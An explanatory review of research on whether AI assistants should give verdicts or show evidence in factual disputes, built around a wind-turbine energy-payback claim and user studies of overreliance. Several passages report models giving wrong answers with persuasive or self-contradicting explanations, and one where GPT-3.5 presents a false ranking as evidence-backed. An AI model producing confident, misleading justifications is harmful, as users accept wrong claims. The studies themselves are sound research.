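# Giving a verdict or showing the evidence: how AI assistants should answer factual disputes

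## The kinds of answer and how their effects are measured

People who disagree about a fact can ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The assistant can say which side is right, show evidence, argue both sides, give odds, or reply with questions of its own. Researchers and designers disagree about which of these an assistant should do when the user has not asked for a particular one. They differ on how often the AI is right, whether evidence informs people or only persuades them, and what people can still judge without the AI.

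A factual dispute is a disagreement that evidence could settle in principle, even if nobody has gathered the evidence yet. One example is whether a wind turbine produces more energy over its life than it took to make, since someone can add up both quantities. Whether a ridge should carry turbines is a dispute about values, because two people can accept the same measurements and still want different things. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, for a practical reason. In medicine or programming, researchers can check what people accept from an AI against an outcome, but life choices and ethical judgments have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Without a benchmark, researchers can't measure how accurate a user has become. Many real disputes mix the two kinds, as when someone who dislikes the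 look of a wind farm also repeats a false claim about its energy.

### One claim, seven answers

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI fact-checking system and eight claims. One claim was that a windmill might turn until it broke down without producing as much energy as it took to build. The sentence comes from a poster that dates back to 2015, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The poster carries the name of Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian professor, who disowned it. Homer-Dixon explains in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’* that David Hughes wrote the text for a 2009 book that Homer-Dixon co-edited. He adds that the poster leaves out the lines just before the one it quotes, where Hughes wrote that at a good site "the energy payback day could be in three years or less", and that in a poor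 location payback might never come.

The energy payback time is how long a turbine must run to return the energy used to make, maintain and dispose of it. In *Developing onshore wind farms in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Pincelli, Hinkley and Brent (2024) estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5 years for a 41-turbine farm expected to last thirty years. New Zealand is unusually windy, and the estimate comes from a model of a farm still under construction. Even so, payback would have to take about sixty times longer before the farm failed to return that energy within its expected life.

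An assistant asked about the claim could answer in any of these ways:

- A bare verdict states that a claim is true or false and gives nothing else: "That is false."
- A verdict with an explanation adds reasons in the AI's own words: "That is false. On a windy site a turbine returns the energy spent on it within about three years, often much sooner, and then runs for decades. The claim comes from a quotation that someone cut short."
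- An answer that quotes evidence gives material from outside the AI, such as a passage, a document or a dataset: "Hughes, who wrote the sentence, put payback at a good site at 'three years or less' and said that in a poor location it 'may be never'. Pincelli and colleagues calculated about half a year for a wind farm in New Zealand."
- A source link is a clickable reference to outside material, here PolitiFact's article on the poster. The user may or may not open it.
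- A two-sided answer gives the best arguments for and against: "For the claim: a two-megawatt turbine contains 260 tonnes of steel, which takes a great deal of coal and ore to make, and on a site with little wind it may never earn that energy back. Against it: developers look for windy sites, where payback takes months or a few years out of a life of about thirty." The assistant can stop there or add a verdict.
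- A stated probability gives the chance that the claim is true, as a number or in words such as "probably": "The chance that a typical commercial turbine never repays its energy is below 1%." (The number is invented.)
- A Socratic answer asks questions meant to lead users to their own judgment: "How many years does a turbine run? How many would it need to return the energy spent on building it? Does that depend on where it stands, and where would a company choose to put one?"

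Assistants often combine these. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people answers with an explanation, with source links, with both or with neither. They use "explanation" for the supporting detail around an answer, without assuming that it describes how the model reached the answer. The explanation may not even support the answer. In one of their AI responses, the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

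Evidence differs from an explanation because it comes from a source other than the AI. When an AI paraphrases a study, the paraphrase is still the AI's text, and a user who wants to check it has to read the study itself. A quotation can still mislead, because someone chose which passage to quote. The words on the wind turbine poster are genuine, but they mislead because the surrounding text is missing.

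Whether the claim is true also depends on how the word "could" is read. Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019), a check by a British fact-checking charity, rated the poster's message incorrect but acknowledged that a turbine in a poor location could in theory fail to repay its energy. The literal claim about what "could" happen to a windmill is therefore close to true, but most people would read the poster as a remark about wind power in general, which is false. A bare verdict leaves the user to guess which reading it addresses, and so does a bare probability unless the assistant restates the claim first, as in the example above.

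Some percentages shown with verdicts are not probabilities. The system that Warren and colleagues tested labelled the wind turbine claim false with "31% certainty". A user could easily read this as a 31% chance that the claim was false, which would mean the claim was probably true and contradict the verdict. Warren and colleagues derived the score from the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts, and told participants to read it as confidence in the verdict.

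### Assisted accuracy and what an average hides

The simplest measure of an answer's effect is assisted accuracy, the share of claims that users judge correctly with the AI's answer in front of them. It falls when users accept the AI's answer when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). Ibrahim and colleagues stress that these are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. People may distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

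In a hypothetical example, users judge 100 claims, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Researchers compare two answer formats against using no AI.

| | Claims | Correct without AI | Correct with format A | Correct with format B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| AI wrong | 20 | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| All claims | 100 | 60 (60%) | 78 (78%) | 78 (78%) |

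The two formats score the same in the bottom row, both 18 points better than having no AI, but the rows above show that they lead to different mistakes. With format A, users accept 18 of the AI's 20 errors, including many they would have avoided on their own, and reject 4 of its correct answers. Users are more cautious with format B, accepting only 10 of the errors but rejecting 12 correct answers.

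The two formats tie only because the AI is right 80% of the time. Compared with format B, format A raises users' accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 40 when the AI is wrong, and these effects cancel when right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one. The break-even accuracy for a pair of formats is the share of questions the AI must get right for both formats to leave users equally accurate, which here is 80%. If users still treated right and wrong answers as they do in the table, format A would leave them more accurate than format B with a better AI, and less accurate with a worse one.

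*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The average gain, weighted by the number of items, is about ten points, which is not close to the gain in either group. The paper presents the gap between the two groups as a sign of overreliance. This is plausible, but people did no worse on the items the AI got wrong than they had done unaided. A fall in accuracy on those items, like the one under format A, would have been stronger evidence.

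Even a split table does not show who changed their mind. Someone who already believed the poster before an AI wrongly confirmed it counts as overreliant, although the AI did not change their belief. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and describe a stricter approach that looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagree at the start. Researchers count how often people who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. To do this, they need to know what people thought beforehand, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to decide alone before seeing the AI's advice.

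Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's can change the behaviour under study. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Few people write down their own answer before asking an assistant. Using a separate group that never sees the AI avoids this problem, but researchers can then compare only averages and can't tell which individuals switched.

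### Confidence and the Brier score

Two people can judge equally many claims correctly and differ greatly in how sure they are. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. The Brier score puts accuracy and confidence into one number. For a single claim it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

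Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The score for a set of claims is the average, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whichever claims are true.

Take two users who each judge ten claims and get seven right. One is 70% confident in every judgment and the other 95%. (A user who is 95% sure that a claim is false gives it a 5% chance of being true, so the gap comes out the same whichever way the claim goes.)

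- The 70% user has a gap of 0.3 on seven claims and 0.7 on three. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.
- The 95% user has a gap of 0.05 on seven claims and 0.95 on three. The average is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725.

Both users are right 70% of the time, but the overconfident one scores worse than someone who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes that a claim has a chance *q* of being true and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. An experiment that records only true-or-false judgments would not detect that an assistant had made people much more confident but no more accurate.

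### Discernment and unassisted accuracy

Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, compute it by subtracting the average accuracy rating people give to false news from the average they give to true news. Measuring discernment helps distinguish good judgment from general suspicion. Suppose people rate true claims at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, and after reading an assistant's answers they rate them at 60 and 30. A study that tested only false claims would report a success, but discernment stayed at 30 points because people became just as much more sceptical of true claims as of false ones.

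The distinction matters because people already lean towards doubt. Across 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, Pfänder and Altay found that people told true news from false fairly well, and were somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true. They conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. Most of these participants were judging headlines in online studies, so the pattern may not hold in a dispute where two people have already taken sides.

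Unassisted accuracy is the share of new claims that users judge correctly without the AI. The claims have to be new because a user who remembers that the poster was wrong may have learned nothing about how to judge other claims. For example, the test could include the claim that solar panels never repay the energy spent on making them. A user who had learned to compare the panels' payback time with their working life would know what to look for. The test also needs a comparison group that practised without the AI, since people may improve or tire over a session whatever the assistant does. Assisted and unassisted accuracy can move in opposite directions, because a reliable bare verdict could raise assisted accuracy while giving users no practice at judging claims themselves.

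### Faults to watch for in the experiments

Many experiments use questions chosen for their difficulty. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 factual questions with two possible answers, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. They reasoned, sensibly, that people consult an assistant about things they do not know. But on a question with two options, a score below 50% means that most people lean towards the wrong answer. When the AI is wrong on such a question, its answer matches what most participants would have said anyway, so agreement looks like overreliance even among people who ignored the AI. Results from such questions are therefore weak evidence about disputes in which users know something relevant.

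Researchers also commonly make the AI wrong half the time, as Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues did, because equal numbers of right and wrong answers make the two cases easy to compare. Separate results for right and wrong answers can still be informative, but the overall average is informative only if the assistant in question really errs that often. With the invented figures above, an AI that is right on half the claims gives users 52.5% accuracy with format A and 67.5% with format B. If the AI is right on 95% of claims, format A does better, with about 91% accuracy compared with 83% for format B.

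This kind of reweighting assumes that users behave the same however often the AI fails, and they may not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams with one, three or five failures, then asked what they would pay to use it for a chance at a $0.50 reward. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, so bids fell by only about 22% as failures rose fivefold. Drawing diagrams is very different from settling factual disputes, and these participants could see each failure, whereas Kim and colleagues never told their participants which answers were wrong. How wary people become of an AI that is wrong half the time therefore depends on whether they can notice its errors.

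Some studies measure trust or satisfaction to answer a question about accuracy, which can mislead. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs and was right 75% of the time. Participants saw either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or pictures of similar meals. They preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but were better at catching the AI's errors with the pictures. The system was much simpler than a current assistant, but Raees and Papangelis also conclude, from the more recent experiments in their review, that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on an AI when they should.

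A study can also measure reliance on the AI, which is related to accuracy but distinct from it. Warren and colleagues at first asked participants whether each claim was true or false. In early trials people read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". A participant who chose more research for the wind turbine claim, where the AI's verdict was correct, may have doubted the verdict, disliked the 31%, or wanted to read further before publishing anything. The share of people who use a correct prediction therefore measures reliance, but it doesn't show how many of the others would have judged the claim correctly.

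## The case for stating what is true

To check the wind turbine claim from scratch, someone would have to add up the energy that goes into steel, concrete, transport and repairs, then estimate how much electricity the turbine will produce at a given site. Most people who argue about the poster couldn't do this, and many couldn't tell a careful estimate from a careless one if an assistant showed them both. One argument for giving a verdict is that people who cannot weigh the evidence do better to accept the judgment of someone who can. Another is that weighing evidence takes time, which people will not spend on most of the questions they ask.

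### Deferring to those who know more

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends relying on human experts. Hardwig, a philosopher, believes that smoking causes lung cancer but does not have the evidence for it, and the same is true of countless other beliefs. Anyone could gather the evidence for a few such beliefs, but nobody has time for all of them, and some evidence makes sense only to people with long training. Hardwig argues that if an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reason to think so, the layperson is rational to believe the claim even without understanding the evidence. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's work and competence, so they add nothing to the expert's evidence for the claim.

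Hardwig concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because people who insist on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts. A patient should therefore not attempt a diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. By this reasoning, an assistant that shows a user a few passages and leaves the conclusion open is inviting the user to make a judgment they lack the expertise to make.

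The argument applies to an AI only if the AI is right more often than the person asking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI model with people recruited online at judging whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. The model, which searched the web and picked out quotations, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The people, who could also search the web, were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view of several people.

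The AI did not have this advantage on every sentence. Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating, and measured the model's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that rating. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of people 71.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, these figures imply about 92% for the AI and 82% for people. Deferring to this AI would therefore improve accuracy on most sentences and reduce it on a minority. The confidence score identifies that minority, so an assistant could state its verdict firmly on the rest and hold back where the score is low.

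### How a novice can judge an expert

Deferring is harder when two apparent experts disagree, as they often do in a public dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between them and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, qualified third parties' assessments of each expert (including degrees and professional credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

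The arguments give a novice limited help, because many of the statements in them take specialist knowledge to check. Goldman suggests that a novice can still learn from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none in return, the first probably knows more, even though the novice can't check the rebuttals. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence of expertise, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject. They are weaker still from an AI assistant, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong.

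Agreement can mislead too. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their number adds little to the guru's credibility, and a rumour is no more credible after four people repeat it without checking it. Similarly, two assistants that relied on the same mistaken web page would agree and both be wrong.

Track record is probably the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for judging an AI. Researchers can test a model on thousands of claims they already know to be true or false, which would hardly be practical with a human expert. But users seldom see the results, and an overall score can hide large differences between kinds of claim.

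Goldman also disagrees with Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. He argues that novices can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without sharing either expert's evidence, for example from hearing the experts argue. Users who get only a verdict don't hear any arguments, so they can't form reasons this way. Goldman's view therefore favours a verdict with an explanation, even for users who can't assess every step of it.

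### Whether a verdict should replace the user's reasoning

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that an authority's judgment gives a person a preemptive reason, "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". An authority is someone whose judgment is more likely to lead to the truth than the person's own. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out this view before criticising it. People don't forget their other reasons, but they stop counting them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. On this view, a user who trusts an assistant makes a mistake by treating its verdict as one consideration among several, if the assistant is an authority.

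The main support for this view is an argument Joseph Raz developed for political authority. Suppose people make up their own minds first, then give the authority's verdict extra weight without always following it. They make mistakes at the authority's rate when they end up agreeing with it and at their own, higher rate when they overrule it, so they can match its accuracy only by never overruling it.

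In a hypothetical example, an assistant is right on 90 of 100 true-or-false questions and a user on 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 42 questions, and the assistant is right on 36 of these and the user on 6. A user who always defers to the assistant gets 90 right, while one who overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets 82.5 right on average.

Zagzebski adds evidence that people are bad at this kind of deference. In the studies Lackey describes, a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

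Raz assumes, however, that the user has no other relevant information. Suppose the user in the example overrules the assistant on only four questions, because its reasoning looks faulty, and is right about three of them. The user then gets 92 right, more than the assistant. On true-or-false questions, overruling the assistant raises accuracy whenever the user is right more than half the time they do it.

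Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view gives people no rational way to reject an outrageous claim. On that view, if churchgoers regard their pastor as a moral authority and the pastor tells them that women are morally inferior to men, they must set aside everything they know to the contrary. Lackey also argues that the view would make it rational for cult members to believe the cult's teachings, since they decide who counts as an authority using beliefs the cult gave them. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers instead.

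An assistant can state a verdict on both Lackey's view and Raz's, but the two differ over what the user should do with it. In the Brazil example from Kim and colleagues, the AI's population figures contradicted its own answer. A user who relied only on the verdict would have accepted a mistake that simple division exposes. Someone who always defers also gets no practice at noticing such mistakes. Lackey's view therefore suits an assistant that sometimes makes visible errors, while Raz's arithmetic is a reason not to overrule it on a hunch.

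### What a verdict saves in time

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, directly compared giving people a verdict with showing them evidence. They recruited 80 people online, divided them into five groups of 16 and had each person judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard to judge because other people had written them from Wikipedia to fool readers.

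One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant. A third group saw a verdict and short explanation from GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT. The model had been given the same paragraphs. The fourth group saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim side by side, with no overall verdict. The fifth saw the paragraphs as well as the verdict and explanation. The researchers discouraged everyone from searching the web.

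GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Users who saw its verdict and explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 73% for users who saw paragraphs of evidence and 59% for users who saw neither. Users with the verdict and explanation were therefore about as accurate as those with the paragraphs, but they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53.

Splitting the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right reveals a large difference that the averages hide. The claims are split the same way for every group, including groups that did not see the verdict.

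| What users saw | Users' accuracy, AI right | Users' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Case for and case against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A correct verdict helped users more than the paragraphs did, but a wrong verdict left them worse off than no help. Many users said they accepted an explanation because it looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic.

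The reasons people gave for disagreeing with the AI bear on the dispute between Raz and Lackey. When users who saw an explanation rejected a correct verdict, they most often relied on personal knowledge or a guess (46.4% of cases). One user believed a false claim about Alcatraz's music room because of a half-remembered tour. Raz's argument predicts such mistakes. When users rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%), and Raz's argument leaves out this kind of information.

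Giving users both sides reduced overreliance, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points where the verdict would have been right. GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for a false claim, such as that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. In the case for that claim, it stated the false ranking as though the Wikipedia evidence supported it. In the case against, it correctly put him fifth. Users most often chose whichever side seemed stronger. Weighting the two columns by GPT-3.5's 78% accuracy gives this group an overall accuracy of roughly 69%.

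The same weighting gives roughly 77% for the group that saw everything, which took 2.7 minutes per claim. Si and colleagues conclude that adding the verdict to the paragraphs brought no benefit, because the differences were not statistically significant. But with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a four-point gain. *CANDY* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a gain. In its test on Chinese misinformation, people helped by an AI model were more accurate than people using web search at every level of education, and people with both did best.

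Si and colleagues also asked users how confident they were and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Among users who had help, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6. Seeing the source paragraphs made users more confident in both their right and wrong judgments than seeing only AI-written text, whether one-sided or two-sided.

These participants were all paid, and the paragraphs were already on their screens. Someone who asks an assistant a question in passing may not read for two and a half minutes, and Warren and colleagues note that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources behind an AI's answer. For users who ignore the evidence, the relevant comparison is between 74% accuracy with a verdict and about 59% without one. The comparison is rough, since people who skim a passage may still learn something, but it is a good reason to put the verdict where users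 will see it.

The time an AI explanation saves also depends on how much evidence there is to read. Ten paragraphs averaging 188 words come to nearly 1,900 words per claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried three paragraphs instead. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. People who judged correctly took an average of 25.4 seconds with an AI explanation, 33.0 with three paragraphs and 45.8 with the whole article. Overall accuracy was 80.8%, 83.1% and 85.7% respectively, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

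The explanation saved less than eight seconds compared with the paragraphs, and people who saw it caught far fewer of the wrong answers. They accepted 86.5% of all answers, though only 70% were right. But this was a harsh test, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify whatever answer it received, even a wrong one. An assistant giving its own verdict would at least be trying to find the right answer.

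Neither experiment separates the effect of a verdict from that of the reasons given with it, though Kim and colleagues included answers with neither explanation nor sources, and Jain and colleagues tested a bare verdict on their 280 low-confidence sentences. Jain's bare verdict made people more accurate when it was right, and when it was wrong the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. When the AI added reasoning and quotations, people reached 86% accuracy where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The reasons apparently made the verdict more persuasive in both cases.

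Search results with selected quotations and no verdict were the only format that raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. But the AI was right on just 60% of them, so its verdicts were unlikely to help. The result is a reason to withhold doubtful verdicts and much weaker evidence about confident ones.

### When the verdict is wrong or unclear

An AI can recognise most falsehoods and still fail to help people judge the news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 about 40 American political headlines, half of them true, and showed its replies to people deciding whether to believe each headline. GPT-3.5 called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It was right about only three of the true headlines, wrong about four and unsure about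 thirteen. Its accuracy on false headlines would therefore have been a poor guide to its accuracy on true ones.

Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw the replies than among people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. DeVerna and colleagues also grouped the headlines by GPT-3.5's reply. When GPT-3.5 labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.75 points. When its reply to a false headline expressed uncertainty, the share who believed it rose by 9.12 points.

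Wrong labels did harm because people followed them. Unsure replies may have done harm because of their wording. GPT-3.5 often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened, and a reader who doubted the headline could take "possible" as a reason to believe it. Only two false headlines received an unsure reply, so the evidence that such replies do harm is weak.

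Another group could choose whether to open each reply, and their discernment was almost the same as with no replies. People who opened the replies were more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't, even when the AI replied "false". DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had made up their minds before looking. Since people chose for themselves, the difference does not show that the replies caused the belief.

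A year later, at the request of reviewers, the researchers added a group that saw fact-checks written by a person. Each fact-check began with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", then described the publisher's reputation and gave a few supporting details. Discernment in this group was 18 points higher than without fact-checks, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people lean towards doubt.

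The human fact-checks were clear and correct about the true headlines, while GPT-3.5 was mostly neither. The comparison is therefore better evidence for clear and correct verdicts, and does not show that people prefer human fact-checkers. Part of the gain may also come from the delay, because participants in 2024 could have known more about the headlines than those in 2023.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent …*, ran similar experiments with a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Their chatbots opened each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", then gave reasons and sources. One chatbot used left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones. They gave the correct label 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. The 705 participants rated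 their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after using a chatbot.

Trust in true headlines rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly called them true and fell by about one point when it wrongly called them false. Trust in false headlines fell by about 0.8 points when the chatbot correctly called them false. When it wrongly called them true, trust rose by less, 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. These shifts occurred even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's, which matters for an assistant that has to answer people on both sides of a dispute.

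The label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, the opposite of what DeVerna and colleagues found for unsure replies. A plain label like this may be harder to mistake for support than a remark that something is possible. For true headlines, the label lowered trust by 0.63 points in one experiment but raised it by 0.19 in the other. The study by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from taking a second look. But a second look would not easily explain why trust moved in opposite directions after "True" and "False".

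### Ratings and written context in fact-checking

Professional fact-checkers also have to choose between a short rating and a written account. In a review of the research, He and colleagues report that warning labels reduce belief in false information and people's willingness to share it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Adding detail or explaining how the label came about can strengthen the effect, although design generally makes only a small difference. Readers often rely on the label instead of looking into the claim. This suggests that the rating produces much of the effect and that context adds to it.

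Labels also have side effects. A mistaken warning lowers trust in accurate content, and people may take unlabeled false content for true when other items are labeled. The second effect could be a problem for an assistant that gives verdicts only when it is confident, since users might read its silence as approval. The assistant would have to say when it had not reached a verdict.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 291 American participants headlines in mock social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly flagged as false. Some participants saw a reference to information that contradicted the post, others saw a remark about suspicious wording, and the rest saw no reason.

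Participants trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. The researchers attribute this to two stereotypes cancelling out, since people see machines as objective and precise but also as lacking human judgment. Participants understood fact-checks based on evidence better than those based on wording. But the evidence-based ones were also more likely to make them think that machines lack judgment, perhaps because they see comparing sources as a human skill.

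Politics may affect whether people respond differently to AI and human fact-checkers. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments based on American and British news from 2020 and 2022. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news outlet.

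Participants in Liao and colleagues' experiment preferred a verdict with some explanation to a verdict alone, but the reported results concern trust and understanding, not accuracy. In Si and colleagues' experiment, users who accepted a wrong verdict often said they did so because the explanation was convincing.

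## The case for showing the evidence

People who see only an AI's explanation can't easily tell when a convincing one is wrong. Showing evidence gives them something the AI did not write, which they can compare with its answer. Suppose an assistant wrongly confirmed the wind turbine claim and explained that steel and concrete take a lot of energy to make. The explanation would be true, but many users would not see that it does not settle the question. If the assistant also quoted Hughes on payback at a good site, a user could notice that the quotation contradicts the verdict.

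Evidence also gives users their own reasons to believe a claim, which Hardwig's laypeople lack. If two friends are in a dispute and an assistant tells one of them that the poster is wrong, the other has to decide whether to trust the assistant, and they can then disagree about the assistant as well as the poster. If the assistant quotes Hughes instead, both can read and check the quotation, whatever they think of AI.

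These arguments assume that people look at the evidence and that it supports what the assistant wrote. Often one of these assumptions is false. Much depends on whether the assistant quotes a passage on the screen or only links to it.

### Explanations and source links

Kim and colleagues directly compared explanations and source links. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight trivia questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers using GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's latest model, and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants saw each of the four kinds of answer in the table below twice, once correct and once incorrect. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

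| What users saw | Users' accuracy, AI right | Users' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People agreed with Theta more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, they agreed more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues do not report the six-point gain on right answers as significant by itself.

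Adding an explanation to the links lowered users' accuracy from 31.8% to 23.1% when Theta was wrong, removing most of the links' benefit, but raised it from 73.4% to 79.9% when Theta was right. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that if an AI is much more accurate than its users, links alone could leave users less accurate overall than links with an explanation.

Links also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.92 with a bare verdict, 5.43 with links, 5.47 with an explanation and 5.61 with both. When people saw a wrong verdict with links, more than two thirds of their answers were still wrong.

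Participants also wrote fewer follow-up questions when a wrong verdict came with links or an explanation. They wrote one 65.3% of the time after a bare verdict, 47.1% with links, 27.6% with an explanation and 25.6% with both. Follow-up questions are another way to discover an error, and an explanation seems to satisfy people before they ask one.

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, report a similar problem in fact-checking. Their 406 participants included journalists and people recruited online. Explanations made the AI's output seem clearer and more useful, but did not consistently improve performance and could lead to overconfidence.

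Readers can still spot an error when an explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil's population. Another concluded that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of the time with a consistent one.

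Even so, people agreed with Theta about 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, although the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. An assistant can't plan to make such slips, and a model that argued more consistently for its wrong answers would give users less warning.

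### Why links might help people who leave them closed

The benefit of links is puzzling because most people didn't use them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they could. Those who did spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who saw links and didn't open them.

When Theta was wrong, people were right 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% when they had links but didn't open them, and 37.0% when they opened them. They opened a link on only a quarter of these questions, so the cases with unopened links account for nearly half of the total gain. If links helped only by letting people read the pages, accuracy with unopened links should have been about the same as with no links.

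Kim and colleagues suggest that links may prompt slower, more careful thinking. But people who didn't open the links spent only about four seconds longer than people who were given none. Warren and colleagues suggest instead that the credibility of the linked sites may matter more than their contents. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since a credible site should have made those more persuasive too.

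The advantage with closed links may simply be due, partly or wholly, to chance. It is less than five points, and the groups compared contain different mixes of people, since those who never open links contribute most of the closed-link cases. There is better evidence that reading the pages helped, as 45 participants said in their comments that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. The 37.0% figure may still overstate the benefit, because people who open links may be more careful to begin with.

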